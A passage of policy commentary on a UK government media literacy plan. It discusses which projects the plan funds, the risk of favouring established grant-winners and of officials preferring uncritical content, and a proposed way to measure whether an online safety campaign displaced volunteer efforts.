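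The plan gives three examples of funded projects: a guide for libraries by a national library organisation, courses run by Durham University, and an online platform that an engineering education charity is testing on 100 young people. None comes from a group that residents set up themselves. Small groups rarely have someone who can write a strong application, so an open competition tends to favour organisations that are already good at winning grants.

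DSIT has community groups teach media literacy. It wants people to recognise misinformation and find trusted sources, and hopes that better evidence will help build trust in authoritative information. A group that taught residents to question the council's own claims would also be teaching media literacy, but an official choosing between applications might prefer a group that taught them to spot fake profiles. Ministers could ease this concern at no expense by stating in each grant agreement that the recipient may criticise the government.

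The parents' campaign gave the department a chance to measure displacement because its pilot ran only in Yorkshire and the Midlands, in February and March 2026. Researchers could count the parents' groups and school talks on online safety in those regions and in similar areas elsewhere, then repeat the count a year later. If volunteers in Leeds had stopped giving talks because parents now had an official website, while volunteers in Newcastle had carried on, the department would know before it extended the campaign nationwide.
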